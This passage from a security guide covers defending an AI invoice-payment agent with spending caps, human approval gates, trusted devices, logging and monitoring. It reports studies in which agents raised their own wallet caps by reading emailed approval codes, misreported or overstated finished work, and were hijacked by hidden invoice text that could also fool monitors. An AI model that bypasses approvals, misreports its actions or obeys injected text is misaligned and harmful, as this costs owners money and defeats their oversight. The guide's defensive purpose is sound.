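2. It applies three limits, on the single payment, on the past 24 hours and on each server.
3. It compares the payment with recent ones and blocks duplicates, in case someone has copied a signed payment and is trying to use it again.
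4. It records the decision in a log designed to reveal tampering.

The per-server limit is weak by itself because an attacker can set up many servers, but the 24-hour limit caps total spending across all of them. The software blocks the payment if the privacy filter crashes. It should also do so if the budget check crashes, or an attacker could get past the limit by crashing the check.

Stantchev tested only the privacy filter, using 2,000 artificial payment descriptions. At the recommended setting, it found 83% of the personal details but only 55% of people's names. Stantchev also explains how to build spending limits for x402 but gives no evidence of how well they work.

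A buyer's spending limit can't fix faults elsewhere in the system. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) demonstrated attacks in which a seller delivered without being paid or a buyer paid and received nothing. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) found that facilitators, the services that verify and settle x402 payments, widely broke basic security rules. An agent that pays and receives nothing may try again, so each task needs a total budget that includes failed purchases.

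### How much the invoice agent could lose

Suppose a hijack takes two days to notice, and assume the worst, that it also defeats the checks on orders and deliveries. With a rolling cap of $45,000, the most that can leave without approval is:

2 × $45,000 = $90,000

With a cap that resets at midnight, the figure would be $135,000, because a 48-hour period can include parts of three calendar days. If nobody checks the account from Friday evening to Monday morning, a hijack could run much longer than two days, so the company allows payments only during working hours.

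Most thieves need the money to reach their own account, which the company has never paid before. New payees can together receive at most $2,000 a day, or $4,000 over two days. If each new payee had a separate $2,000 limit instead, a thief with 20 accounts could take $40,000 a day. The other $86,000 could go only to established suppliers, and the company would have a good chance of getting it back or deducting it from later bills, unless a supplier was behind the attack.

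The expected loss also depends on how often hijacks succeed. If attackers send 1,000 malicious emails a year and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the company should expect:

1,000 × 0.001 = 1 successful hijack a year

This is an average. If the attempts are independent, there is a 37% chance of no successful hijack in a given year and a 26% chance of two or more. Multiplying the average by the maximum loss gives an upper estimate of the yearly cost:

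| Limits in force | Maximum loss per hijack | Expected loss per year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| $45,000 daily cap | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Daily cap, counting only money sent to new payees | $4,000 | $4,000 |

The success rate is the least certain number here, and the company can't choose it. If it were 1%, the company should expect ten hijacks a year, costing up to $900,000 under the daily cap alone. The amount sent to new payees would still be at most $40,000.

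### What a tighter cap costs

A lower cap reduces the maximum loss but holds up more genuine invoices. How many depends on how much the daily total varies. Suppose every small invoice is for $1,200 and a month has ten quiet days with 20 invoices each, six ordinary days with 30 and four busy days with 40. That adds up to the usual 540 invoices and $648,000. If staff spend ten minutes on each invoice that the cap blocks, the results are:

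| Daily cap | Invoices blocked per month | Staff time | Maximum loss in two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0 | None | $100,000 |
| $45,000 | 12 | 2 hours | $90,000 |
| $40,000 | 28 | 4 hours 40 minutes | $80,000 |
| $35,000 | 50 | 8 hours 20 minutes | $70,000 |
| $30,000 | 90 | 15 hours | $60,000 |

Later reductions in the spending limit block more invoices than earlier ones. Lowering the limit from $50,000 to $45,000 blocks 12 more invoices a month, while lowering it from $35,000 to $30,000 blocks another 40, though both reduce the maximum loss by $10,000.

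The company could hold blocked invoices until a quieter day instead of sending them to staff. That works only if the cap is above the daily average of $32,400. At $30,000 a day, the agent could pay at most $600,000 a month, so the queue would grow by $48,000, or 40 invoices, every month.

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in a small simulation of agents buying data. Limits of $10 per request and $100 per day cut total spending from $550 to $400 but raised the number of blocked requests from 40 to 70. The tests included deliberate overspending and forged tokens as well as normal purchases, so the totals don't show how many of the extra blocks were mistakes. Before switching on a cap, a company can check how many legitimate payments it would block by running it against the last few months of payments.

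The limit on new payees disrupts payments much less than a lower daily cap would. If the company pays ten invoices a month from new suppliers, two will sometimes arrive on the same day and total more than $2,000, so one will have to wait or go to a person for approval. The other 530 small invoices are unaffected. The limit will also apply when a large supplier changes banks, and someone will have to confirm the new account before the company can pay that supplier's usual bills.

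## Requiring human approval that the agent cannot supply

Several of the company's spending limits are approval gates, which stop an action, in this case a payment, until a person approves it. A gate can fail because the person approves without checking, or because the agent supplies the approval itself.

### Choosing what needs approval

If someone had to approve all 600 invoices a month, they would make about 30 decisions a day. At ten minutes each, that would take five hours a day, which is most of the work the company wanted the agent to do. Approving only invoices of $5,000 or more would take three decisions and half an hour a day, and would still cover 46% of the money.

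The amount is a poor guide by itself, because a thief can ask for $4,900. The company therefore adds other triggers:

- **A new payee or account.** Someone approves the account once, when it goes into the supplier records.
- **A changed rule.** Raising a spending limit or adding to the allowlist can release many payments at once, so it needs a stronger gate than any single payment.
- **Irreversibility.** The company can cancel an ordinary payment during its overnight hold. An urgent payment that skips the hold needs approval even if it is small.

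EU payment law makes similar distinctions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out when banks must apply strong customer authentication. A payer has to authenticate to create or change a list of trusted payees, but the bank may then skip authentication for payments to anyone on the list. The bank may also skip it for online payments of up to €30, if the payer's previous such payments since last authenticating total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

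The invoice agent needs up to about 82 approvals a month, or about four a day: 60 for large invoices, about 12 for invoices that exceed the daily cap, and at most ten for new supplier accounts. Urgent payments and changes to the limits should be rare.

### What the approver must see

The information an approver needs to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. For example, a $4,900 payment looks ordinary to an approver who doesn't know that it is the fifth to the same supplier that day. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a problem that agents add to older permission systems.

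Prompts can also describe an action in terms that conceal its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to approve "payment job 417" would be just as unhelpful to an accounts manager. She needs something more like this:

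```
PAY        $9,200.00
TO         Supplier's name (bank confirms name matches account)
ACCOUNT    On file since March 2023, no recent changes
ORDER      2291, $9,200.00, unpaid
DELIVERY   Recorded by warehouse three days ago
TODAY      No other payments to this supplier
UNDO       Possible until 9 a.m. tomorrow
```

The last line is included because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action. Every line comes from the bank or the company's records. If the agent wrote a summary instead, it could pass on a false story from the invoice to the manager in its own words.

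It also helps if the manager can change a payment as well as accept or refuse it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents service has one mode for simple confirmation and another that lets a person change the details first. With the second, she could cut the dishonest supplier's $4,800 invoice to the agreed $3,900.

### Approval fatigue

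In August 2026, NIST warned that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of "consent fatigue". It compared this with MFA bombing, in which an attacker who has a stolen password sends the victim login requests until the victim approves one. An agent that asks for approval too often can get its user into the habit of approving requests, even without an attacker. The approvals then no longer provide accountability, which was one reason for requiring them.

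In 80 of the file-damage reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. The researchers explain that these users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests, especially under time pressure. The company's software therefore shouldn't treat 50 approvals in a row as evidence that the manager no longer wants to be asked.

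Sending a reviewer more requests can make the outcome worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a guard that sends five approval requests with one that sends hundreds. By the 300th harmless request, the reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one too. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not from observing people, but it suggests that a thief could tire the approver with many doubtful invoices before sending the one they want paid. The company could limit the manager's queue to ten requests a day and let the rest wait.

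#### Agreeing the permitted actions in advance

NIST describes approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of approval requests. A person approves a set of actions beforehand, and the agent can carry them out without asking again. The company's policy engine already does much of this when it lets the agent pay small invoices that match an order and a delivery.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a version of this idea on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, another decided only the cases that a model referred to them, and the third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private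 data.

| Method | Excess actions blocked | Requests per person | Average time, including set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Decide cases referred by a model | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Set rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection, because people mostly used the rules to postpone the decision. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an excess action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Protection was significantly weaker than when people had to approve every action, but not significantly weaker than in the model-assisted group after correction for multiple comparisons.

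The participants had no real money at stake, and some may have welcomed a lounge pass they hadn't asked for, so these rates don't show how often an accounts manager would approve a fraud. But people asked to approve every action still let through 40% of the excess ones, and the session lasted only a few minutes, so months of habit can't explain the result. The company should therefore write rules that settle most cases. For example, the policy engine should refuse an invoice that exceeds its order rather than ask the manager whether to pay it anyway.

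*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists ways to keep the remaining approvals meaningful. Some would suit a small finance team:

- Staff regularly process a few invoices without the agent, so they remember what a normal one looks like.
- They take turns as approver.
- The approver gains nothing from a quick yes. Someone whose bonus depends on clearing the backlog is a poor choice.
- An auditor later checks a sample of approvals for signs that nobody read them.

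Fewer approval requests do not necessarily mean less oversight. The Singapore Consensus describes data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users more often let agents act without asking, but also interrupt them more often.

### Agents that raised their own spending cap

Even a careful approver is no help if the agent can approve requests in her place. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech and Yale published in October, tested this on Circle's wallets for AI agents. An owner can cap what an agent spends from such a wallet, and changing the cap requires entering a one-time code that Circle emails to the owner.

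The researchers put 10 USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar, in a real wallet and set the daily cap at one cent. The agent had three tools, for the owner's email, the web and the wallet. Its standing instructions told it to act only on the user's requests, to treat emails as data and to ask if a request conflicted with the user's constraints. None of the tasks mentioned the cap. Ten models went through three experiments, with 20 runs per model in each:

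| Task | Attacker | Models that raised the cap at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Pay three one-cent invoices | None | 9 of 10 |
| Pay three one-cent invoices | Sends an email encouraging the agent to raise the cap | 7 of 10 |
| Summarise the inbox | Impersonates the owner by email and requests a payment | 5 of 10, all of which also paid the attacker |

In the first experiment, the wallet refused payments above the cap, but the agent could then ask Circle to raise the cap, find the code in the inbox and enter it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the daily cap to $5 to pay three cents. It told the user afterwards and offered to reverse the change. In one run of the second experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported only that it had paid all the invoices.

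Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never tried to raise the cap when there was no attacker. It paid what the cap allowed and reported the remaining invoices. Seeing no attempts in 20 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to 14%, if the runs were independent. Rates varied between models and did not closely follow capability, so a company could switch to a stronger model and find that its cap no longer holds.

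The attacker's email in the second experiment had no clear overall effect. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the cap less often when they received it, because they treated the email as a likely injection and left the decision to the user. In the third experiment, the Qwen and DeepSeek models often paid the attacker, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so once. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the GPT and Claude models largely resisted. A model that resists attackers well can therefore still bypass an approval gate to finish a legitimate task.

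#### Limits of the experiments

The set-up made it easy for the agent to raise the cap itself, because it had a command for doing so and access to the inbox that received the code. In the payment experiments, the user had also told it that it was working without human supervision. A model might take a one-cent cap less seriously than a $45,000 one, and the researchers tested only one wallet and one way of building the agent. However, the attacks might have succeeded more often if the researchers had tailored the emails to each model instead of using the same ones for all of them.

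These were controlled tests, not thefts from Circle's customers. CoinTurk's *Yale ve Cornell, AI ajanların cüzdan limitlerini izinsiz artırdığını buldu* notes that wallets from Coinbase and MetaMask have similar approval designs, but nobody has shown that agents bypassed those designs.

#### Circle's response

Breckenridge and colleagues told Circle about the results on 22 September 2026. They report that Circle then added a warning to its documentation. Circle now tells users to enter the code themselves and never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email. In another version of its guide, apparently an older one, Circle presented inbox access as an option that would let the agent log in and perform every wallet operation. CoinTurk found no announced change to the product beyond the warning.

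The warning is sensible, but it relies on the owner to keep the agent out of the inbox. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that an agent might still get in through a stored password or a browser that is already logged in. Circle's *Skill*, a page of instructions for agents, also states that a human must enter the code, but the code does not show who typed it.

In a demonstration published by Circle, eight agents paid for data and placed predictions during three matches, and none exceeded its spending limit. The builders had made it impossible for the agents to raise their own limits.

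The company with the invoice agent can do the same with little effort. It should give its agents no tool that changes a limit, and send approval codes to a mailbox that no agent can read. The reader in the redesigned system opens only the invoice mailbox, so it could not see a code sent to the manager's own address.

### Why a separate device is necessary

These measures keep the agent away from the approval channel as long as nothing else on the computer gives it a way in. Breckenridge and colleagues proved that if the agent has taken over the whole computer, no approval system can be secure when every message between the person and the service passes through that computer.

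Suppose the bank sends an approval request to the manager's computer. Normally the computer shows her the request, she clicks "yes", and the computer sends her answer back. An agent that controls the computer can instead run software that imitates her side of the exchange and answers "yes" without showing her the request. The bank receives exactly the messages it would receive if she had approved, so it can't reject this approval without also rejecting her real ones.

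A more complicated exchange doesn't help, because the imitation can use anything that would have appeared on her screen. A password helps only until she types it, because the agent can copy it then. Approval prompts built into an agent's own software have the same weakness. An agent that can run commands on the same computer might start a program beforehand that supplies the approval while the agent is paused.

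The theorem doesn't imply that every agent will do this. Breckenridge and colleagues accept that sandboxes and restricted permissions often work, but a gate that depends on them will fail if they do.

The way out is a trusted device that the agent doesn't control. Adding any second device is not enough, because the agent might be able to impersonate it. The device needs protection on both sides:

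- Between the person and the device, either the device can show her something the agent can't read, or she can give it an answer the agent can't forge.
- Between the device and the service, either the service can send something the agent can't read, or the device can send something the agent can't forge.

Breckenridge and colleagues proved that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient. In practice, the second depends on attestation, in which the maker of the device or its operating system signs evidence that a secret key was created inside a genuine device. Without attestation, the agent could register its own key and the service would not detect it.

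#### Comparing the devices

The researchers distinguish two levels of protection. The weaker one assumes that the approver wants to keep control. The stronger one works even if she tries to hand her approvals over to the agent, perhaps because she is tired of the requests. With that protection, she can't later blame the agent for an approval that came from her device.

| Method | Main weakness | Protection |
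|---|---|---|
| Code by email or text | An agent that can read the messages can use the code | Neither level |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | The agent can copy the app's secret from the computer screen during set-up, and a code works for any action | Neither level |
| App that asks for approval by push notification | The agent may be able to register its own key during set-up | Neither level |
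| Security key with a button but no screen | The computer can show one action while the key signs another | Neither level |
| Hardware wallet, with a key the owner can recover from a written phrase | The owner can give the key to the agent | Weaker |
| Hardware wallet or bank token with a screen, and a key that can't leave it | People must carry a special device | Stronger |
| Attested phone running Countersign | Depends on the phone's operating system | Stronger |

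Some of these ratings depend on the software. Ledger's hardware wallets could reach the stronger level if someone wrote an app for this purpose. Duo's push approvals might reach it on Android if the service trusted Duo to check the keys, display the exact action and report the answer honestly, none of which the service can verify itself.

### Countersign

Countersign is the researchers' open-source prototype for ordinary phones. It could approve the $9,200 payment as follows:

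1. During set-up, the manager's phone creates a key in its secure hardware. It sends the payment software the public half of the key, with evidence tracing back to Google or Apple that the genuine Countersign app is responsible for it.
2. When a payment needs approval, the payment software sends the exact details to the app.
3. The app displays them, and the manager approves with her fingerprint or face. The sensor reports to the secure hardware, so the agent can't imitate her with a simulated tap.
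4. The key signs the text on the screen. The payment software checks the signature and sends only that payment.

The central logic takes about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each type of phone. The prototype still depends on the phone's operating system to display the right text. On Android, the service can request a fresh check of the device with every approval, although this may miss a compromise after the phone last started. On an iPhone, the service can't detect whether someone has removed Apple's restrictions, and it relies on the app to require a fingerprint or face. Countersign also has no procedure yet for recovering a lost key.

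New EU payment rules will require authentication methods that don't depend solely on a smartphone, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October and that the texts now await the European Parliament. A bank token with its own screen could serve people who don't use the app.

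None of these devices can make the manager read what she approves. Breckenridge and colleagues leave that problem out of their model, along with the choice of which actions need approval. With only four requests a day, she at least has time to read each one.

### Tying the approval to the amount and payee

Signing the exact payment resembles dynamic linking, a requirement EU banks already know. Under the European Commission's 2018 regulation, when strong customer authentication applies to an online payment, the payer must be able to see the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both and become invalid if either changes. If the manager approves $9,200 for a supplier, the code can't authorise $9,300 or a payment to someone else. AP2's trusted surface serves a similar purpose for purchases by shopping agents.

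The rule is looser for batches. Suppose the manager approves three invoices together, for $9,200, $6,100 and $12,300. The code must be specific to the three payees and the total of $27,600, but the regulation doesn't mention the individual amounts. An agent could move $3,000 from one supplier to another without changing the total or the list of payees. *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, concerns whether the payer needs to know every payee. The company can avoid both problems by displaying and signing each payment in the batch separately.

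The rule may not cover European companies' supplier payments, because banks can skip strong customer authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems if regulators are satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. A company can still build dynamic linking into its own approval gate.

Dynamic linking would not have stopped the agents that raised their limits. Even if each emailed code had worked for only one new limit, the agent could have chosen that limit and read the code. With a screenless security key, the agent can't press the button, but it can mislead the person who does about what they are approving. Secure approval must be tied to the exact action and given through a channel that the agent can't use.

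Even then, someone may deceive the manager into approving the wrong payment. In The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026), Karl Illing of the consultancy msg for banking puts such deception at around 70% of fraud volume in credit transfers. Staff at the Australian construction firm that lost AU$900,000 could have seen the correct amount and the thief's account number on a secure device and still approved the payment. The most useful warning would have been that the account was new.

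## Monitoring the agent and responding to incidents

Some bad payments will get past both the spending limits and the approver. The company then has to detect them, prevent more and try to recover the money, all of which depend on records it was already keeping.

### What to record

The log should let somebody who wasn't there reconstruct a payment, from the email that started it to the bank's confirmation. For the $9,200 payment of invoice 417, it needs these entries:

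| Entry | Content | System that writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and source | Email number, sender, arrival time and a fingerprint of the attachment | Mail server |
| Reader's output | Supplier, order 2291, $9,200, due date, no reason for referral | Software around the reader |
| Tool call | Request to pay invoice 417 against order 2291 | Software around the payer |
| Parameters | The amount and account number that the payment software added | Payment software |
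| Policy decision | Allowed, with the result of each check and the version of the rules | Policy engine |
| Identity | The payer, acting for the accounts manager, with the token's number | Authorisation server |
| Approval | The manager's signature on the exact payment | Payment software |
| Result | The bank's reference, the amount, the receiving account and the time | Bank |

Related log entries should share a reference so that an investigator can link them. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends recording the time of an event separately from the time the system processed it. The bank's confirmation may arrive an hour after the payment, and an investigator who has only the arrival time could get the order of events wrong.

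The log should include refused requests. If the policy engine refuses a hijacked agent's first 20 payment attempts, the bank statement will look normal, and the refusals may be the only sign of an attack. The log should also record which versions of the model, standing instructions and tool descriptions the agent was using, since a change to any of them could explain a change in its behaviour.

Recording only what staff asked for would miss most of what an agent does. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that the security firm BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands from coding agents over four weeks, in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten commands per request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that logs of agents' actions can become huge and repetitive. The company can save space by storing each document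 once and referring to it by its fingerprint everywhere else.

It also has to keep the logs long enough. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga points out that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach by its agents after 84 days, and Google took roughly four months to confirm another. The invoice agent has a similar problem, because a false note in a supplier record may cause a bad payment months after the email that planted it. A year would be a more sensible minimum.

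### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy evidence, intentionally or not. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time, and it does both. The agencies advise denying agents write access to logs and holding any deletion request until a person has reviewed it.

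For the same reason, the best record of an action comes from the system that received it. The bank has a record of which account it paid, even if the agent doesn't mention the payment. TechRadar's contributor recommends treating the agent's report of what it did as a claim rather than evidence.

*CURA* (2026) shows how unreliable such claims can be. It studied agents that operate a computer through its screen and found 64 cases in which an agent falsely claimed to have finished its task. In 61 of them the agent reported no obstacle, although the records of failed tasks often showed uncertainty and repeated attempts. OpenAI's research model similarly left the borrowed cryptocurrency account out of its final report. An agent's explanation is still worth keeping because it may mention the email or tool result that misled the agent, but investigators have to check it against other records.

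Each time the bank confirms a payment, the company can use software to compare the confirmation with the policy engine's approvals and with the accounts that employees have approved. A payment with no matching approval suggests that somebody has bypassed the policy engine. If the amounts differ, something may have altered the order after the model wrote it. The comparison doesn't use a language model, so persuasive text in an invoice can't affect it.

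### Rules, baselines and a second model

#### Fixed rules

A fixed rule raises an alarm when a stated condition is true, such as two suppliers changing banks on the same morning. Rules take little computing power, and the person who receives an alarm can see exactly what caused it, but rules detect only the conditions that someone thought to include.

Strict rules can also produce many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites research on formal rules that caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, the invoice agent would set off about 176 false alarms a month. Some would occur because the rule was applied correctly but was incomplete. For example, it might flag a payment that the purchasing manager had properly agreed to but nobody had recorded.

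#### Statistical baselines

A baseline describes normal behaviour, such as how many payments the agent makes per hour or how much each supplier usually bills. The monitor flags large departures from it. This can reveal an attack that nobody anticipated, but a new supplier or a busy December can look just as unusual.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts coding agents' failures using patterns learned from their past work. Checking a run took 0.006 milliseconds and needed no machine-learning model. At the strictest setting, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. These were ordinary failures, so the result doesn't show how well the method would detect attacks.

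A baseline is weakest against an attacker who behaves normally. A thief using the payer's identity to send one plausible payment a day may never stand out. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes detectors that use only the names of the tools an agent calls, the number of parameters and the length of the results. An attacker's words can't manipulate such a detector, because it doesn't process them. But the original invoice agent would have called the same tool with the same number of parameters whether it paid the supplier or the thief, so the detector could easily miss the difference.

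#### A second model

A second language model can read an unusual case and judge whether the agent's action makes sense. It costs more than the other two methods, roughly doubling the bill for model calls if it reads everything the agent read. Its accuracy depends heavily on what the company asks it to judge.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor configurations using AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. On prompt injection, monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99, compared with 0.52 for monitors that judged the content of the conversation.

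The test's design helps to explain the gap. Every transcript contained an injection, and in the harmless ones the agent refused to follow it. The monitor therefore couldn't separate the two groups by looking for suspicious text, and had to detect whether the agent had obeyed. The company faces the same problem, since it may receive many hidden instructions that have no effect. The 0.99 may be too high for real attacks, because all the injections used one published method and a single model wrote the rest of every transcript.

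A malicious invoice can deceive a monitor that reads it, as well as the agent. An attacker might hide a sentence in the invoice stating that the security team has already cleared the payment and that monitors should report no risk. If the agent and the monitor run on the same model, the sentence may well deceive both. The company can reduce this risk by running the monitor on a model from another developer and showing it only the tool call and the company's own records. The monitor should be able to stop a payment but never to release one that a rule has blocked.

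In the injection transcripts, Pramod and colleagues found that the agent usually took only two messages to go from its first harmful commitment to the completed action. A monitor that reviews finished sessions would identify the hijack after the money had gone, but the company's overnight hold gives even a slow monitor until morning to catch a payment.

The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone. For the invoice agent, fixed rules are precise enough to trigger an automatic stop, while baselines and a second model are better for flagging payments for a person to review during the hold.

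### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one payment in 6,000 is fraudulent. At 600 payments a month, that means one fraud every ten months. A monitor catches 95% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. Over 6,000 payments, the company should expect:

5,999 × 0.01 ≈ 60 false alarms

1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms

That is about 63 false alarms for every true one, so any given alarm has only a 1.6% chance of being right. In general, if *p* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, *d* the share of frauds the monitor catches and *f* the share of genuine payments it flags, then the share of alarms that are true is:

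*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Catching every fraud would hardly improve this ratio, which would still be 60 false alarms to every true one. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower the ratio to about 6 to 1. A ratio of 1 to 1 would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.016%. To confirm a rate that low, the company would need around 19,000 genuine payments without a single false alarm, or more than two and a half years of invoices.

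Research results can hide this problem because test sets contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. At 10%, a monitor on the invoice agent would raise 60 false alarms a month. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* uses a more practical measure, the number of alerts per 1,000 sessions, which a company can use to estimate how much work to expect.

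At a 1% false-alarm rate, a company of this size would get six false alarms a month, which would take only an hour to check at ten minutes each. The bigger risk is that the people checking them develop the same fatigue as approvers. If each alarm stopped the agent, the agent would also stop unnecessarily six times a month. A bank that handled a million payments a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day from the same monitor.

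#### Watching only new payees

Most thieves need the company to pay a new account. Only about ten invoices a month, or 100 out of every 6,000, come from new suppliers. If the fraudulent invoice is among those 100, checking only them avoids any false alarms on the other 5,900.

| Method | Genuine payments stopped in ten months | Chance of stopping the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor every payment | 60 | 95% |
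| Monitor payments to new payees only | 1 | 95% |
| Hold every payment to a new payee until an employee phones the supplier | 99 | Depends on the call |

One false alarm is probably too low an estimate, because new suppliers have no payment history and payments to them tend to look unusual. If the monitor flagged 10% of these payments, it would raise about ten false alarms in ten months, still far fewer than 60.

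Holding all of them stops more genuine payments than the other options, but it is the best choice for this company. It means ten calls a month, and employees already have to confirm each new account before it goes into the supplier records. The call also works when the invoice looks normal, as long as the employee uses a phone number from an independent source.

Neither of these narrower methods will catch an established supplier that inflates its bills. The company can look for inflated bills in a weekly report of the suppliers whose totals have risen most. This is slower, but such losses are easier to recover.

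### Stopping automatically

If an agent can send nine payments before someone reads an alarm, the alarm has to stop the agent automatically. Securities markets have faced the same problem. Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, requires brokers with access to a market to check orders before they reach it. Their systems must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. With limited exceptions, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer's trading program can't switch them off.

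In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, 97 internal emails mentioned the error before the market opened, but they were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from seven servers where it had been working correctly. An automatic stop would not have depended on anyone reading the emails, and it would have given staff time to find the fault before trying to fix it.

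The company could stop the payer automatically when any of these things happens:

- The bank confirms a payment that has no matching approval, or that went to an account no employee has approved.
- The policy engine refuses five requests within an hour.
- The log or a monitor stops working. The NIST, NSA and CISA practices of October 2026 recommend a shutdown policy for this, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.
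- Something uses a canary, a decoy that no legitimate task touches. The company could leave a false bank password in a shared folder, where only an agent or intruder looking for other people's credentials would try it.

Like a spending limit, the stop has to work outside the model, by acting on the payment software and the agent's credentials.

Unnecessary stops do some harm. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend entire systems. An attacker could also trigger stops by sending invoices that the policy engine is sure to refuse. The company can limit the disruption by pausing payments to one supplier when the engine repeatedly refuses that supplier's invoices, and pausing the whole payer only when refusals involve several suppliers. It can also stop more readily than a broker can, because most of its invoices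 aren't due for weeks.

### Responding to a bad payment

Robert Saul, who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, advised companies at a NIST workshop in May 2026 to prepare a decision tree in advance, showing what they can isolate without breaking their operations and what they would lose by doing nothing (Saul, 2026). Staff also need a list of every identity, key and token the agent uses, and someone on duty must have the authority to stop the agent without asking first.

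Suppose a developer who wants to clear a backlog gives the payer back its old tool for editing supplier records and adds a "notes" field to the reader's output. Early on Monday, a hidden sentence in an invoice reaches the payer through that field. The payer puts a thief's account on file and requests $1,900, just under the daily limit for new payees. The payment leaves the overnight hold at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. At 9:10 the payer requests another $1,900 for the same account. At 9:20 the software finds that the bank has paid an account no employee approved and stops the payer.

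The company then works through eight steps:

1. Stop the agent. The automatic stop has blocked the payer, but someone should confirm that no other copy can still pay and freeze everything in the overnight hold. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that has access to several services, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports.
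2. Revoke its credentials. Stopping a program doesn't cancel tokens it has already obtained. Staff should revoke the identities of the payer and the reader, the manager's token for the payment run, and any password that appeared in either agent's context.
3. Recall the payments. Someone cancels the $1,900 still in the hold and phones the bank's fraud team about the $1,900 that has gone, with its reference and the receiving account. Getting it back now depends on the receiving bank, and on whether the thief has moved the money. A colleague should make this call while others carry out the first two steps.
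4. Preserve the context and logs. Staff copy both agents' contexts, the invoice, the refused requests and the exact versions of the model, instructions and rules. Nobody should delete or rebuild anything before this. A model may respond differently to the same input, so rerunning the invoice later is no substitute for the original record.
5. Find other agents that read the same content. Staff search for the sender, the attachment's fingerprint and the wording of the hidden sentence. An agent that summarises the company's mail may have read the same invoice. They also check every recent change to the supplier records, and warn the real supplier that someone may have broken into its mailbox.
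6. Fix the cause. The company removes the editing tool and the notes field. It also moves the check on approved accounts to before the payment leaves the hold, where it would have stopped both payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a method called Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes in the system as a whole. In this case it would ask why one developer could make both changes without review.
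7. Retest. The company replays the incident and reruns the attacks that worked in earlier tests.
8. Restart in stages. The payer might only draft payments for a week, then make small ones under a lower daily cap. A named manager should record the decision to restart and any risk that remains.

A clean replay at step 7 can be misleading. If the hidden sentence worked on the payer only one time in five, it would have a 33% chance of failing five times in a row even if the company had fixed nothing. The company should therefore also repeat its test of the policy engine without a model, this time including a request to change a supplier's account.

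### The October 2026 practices

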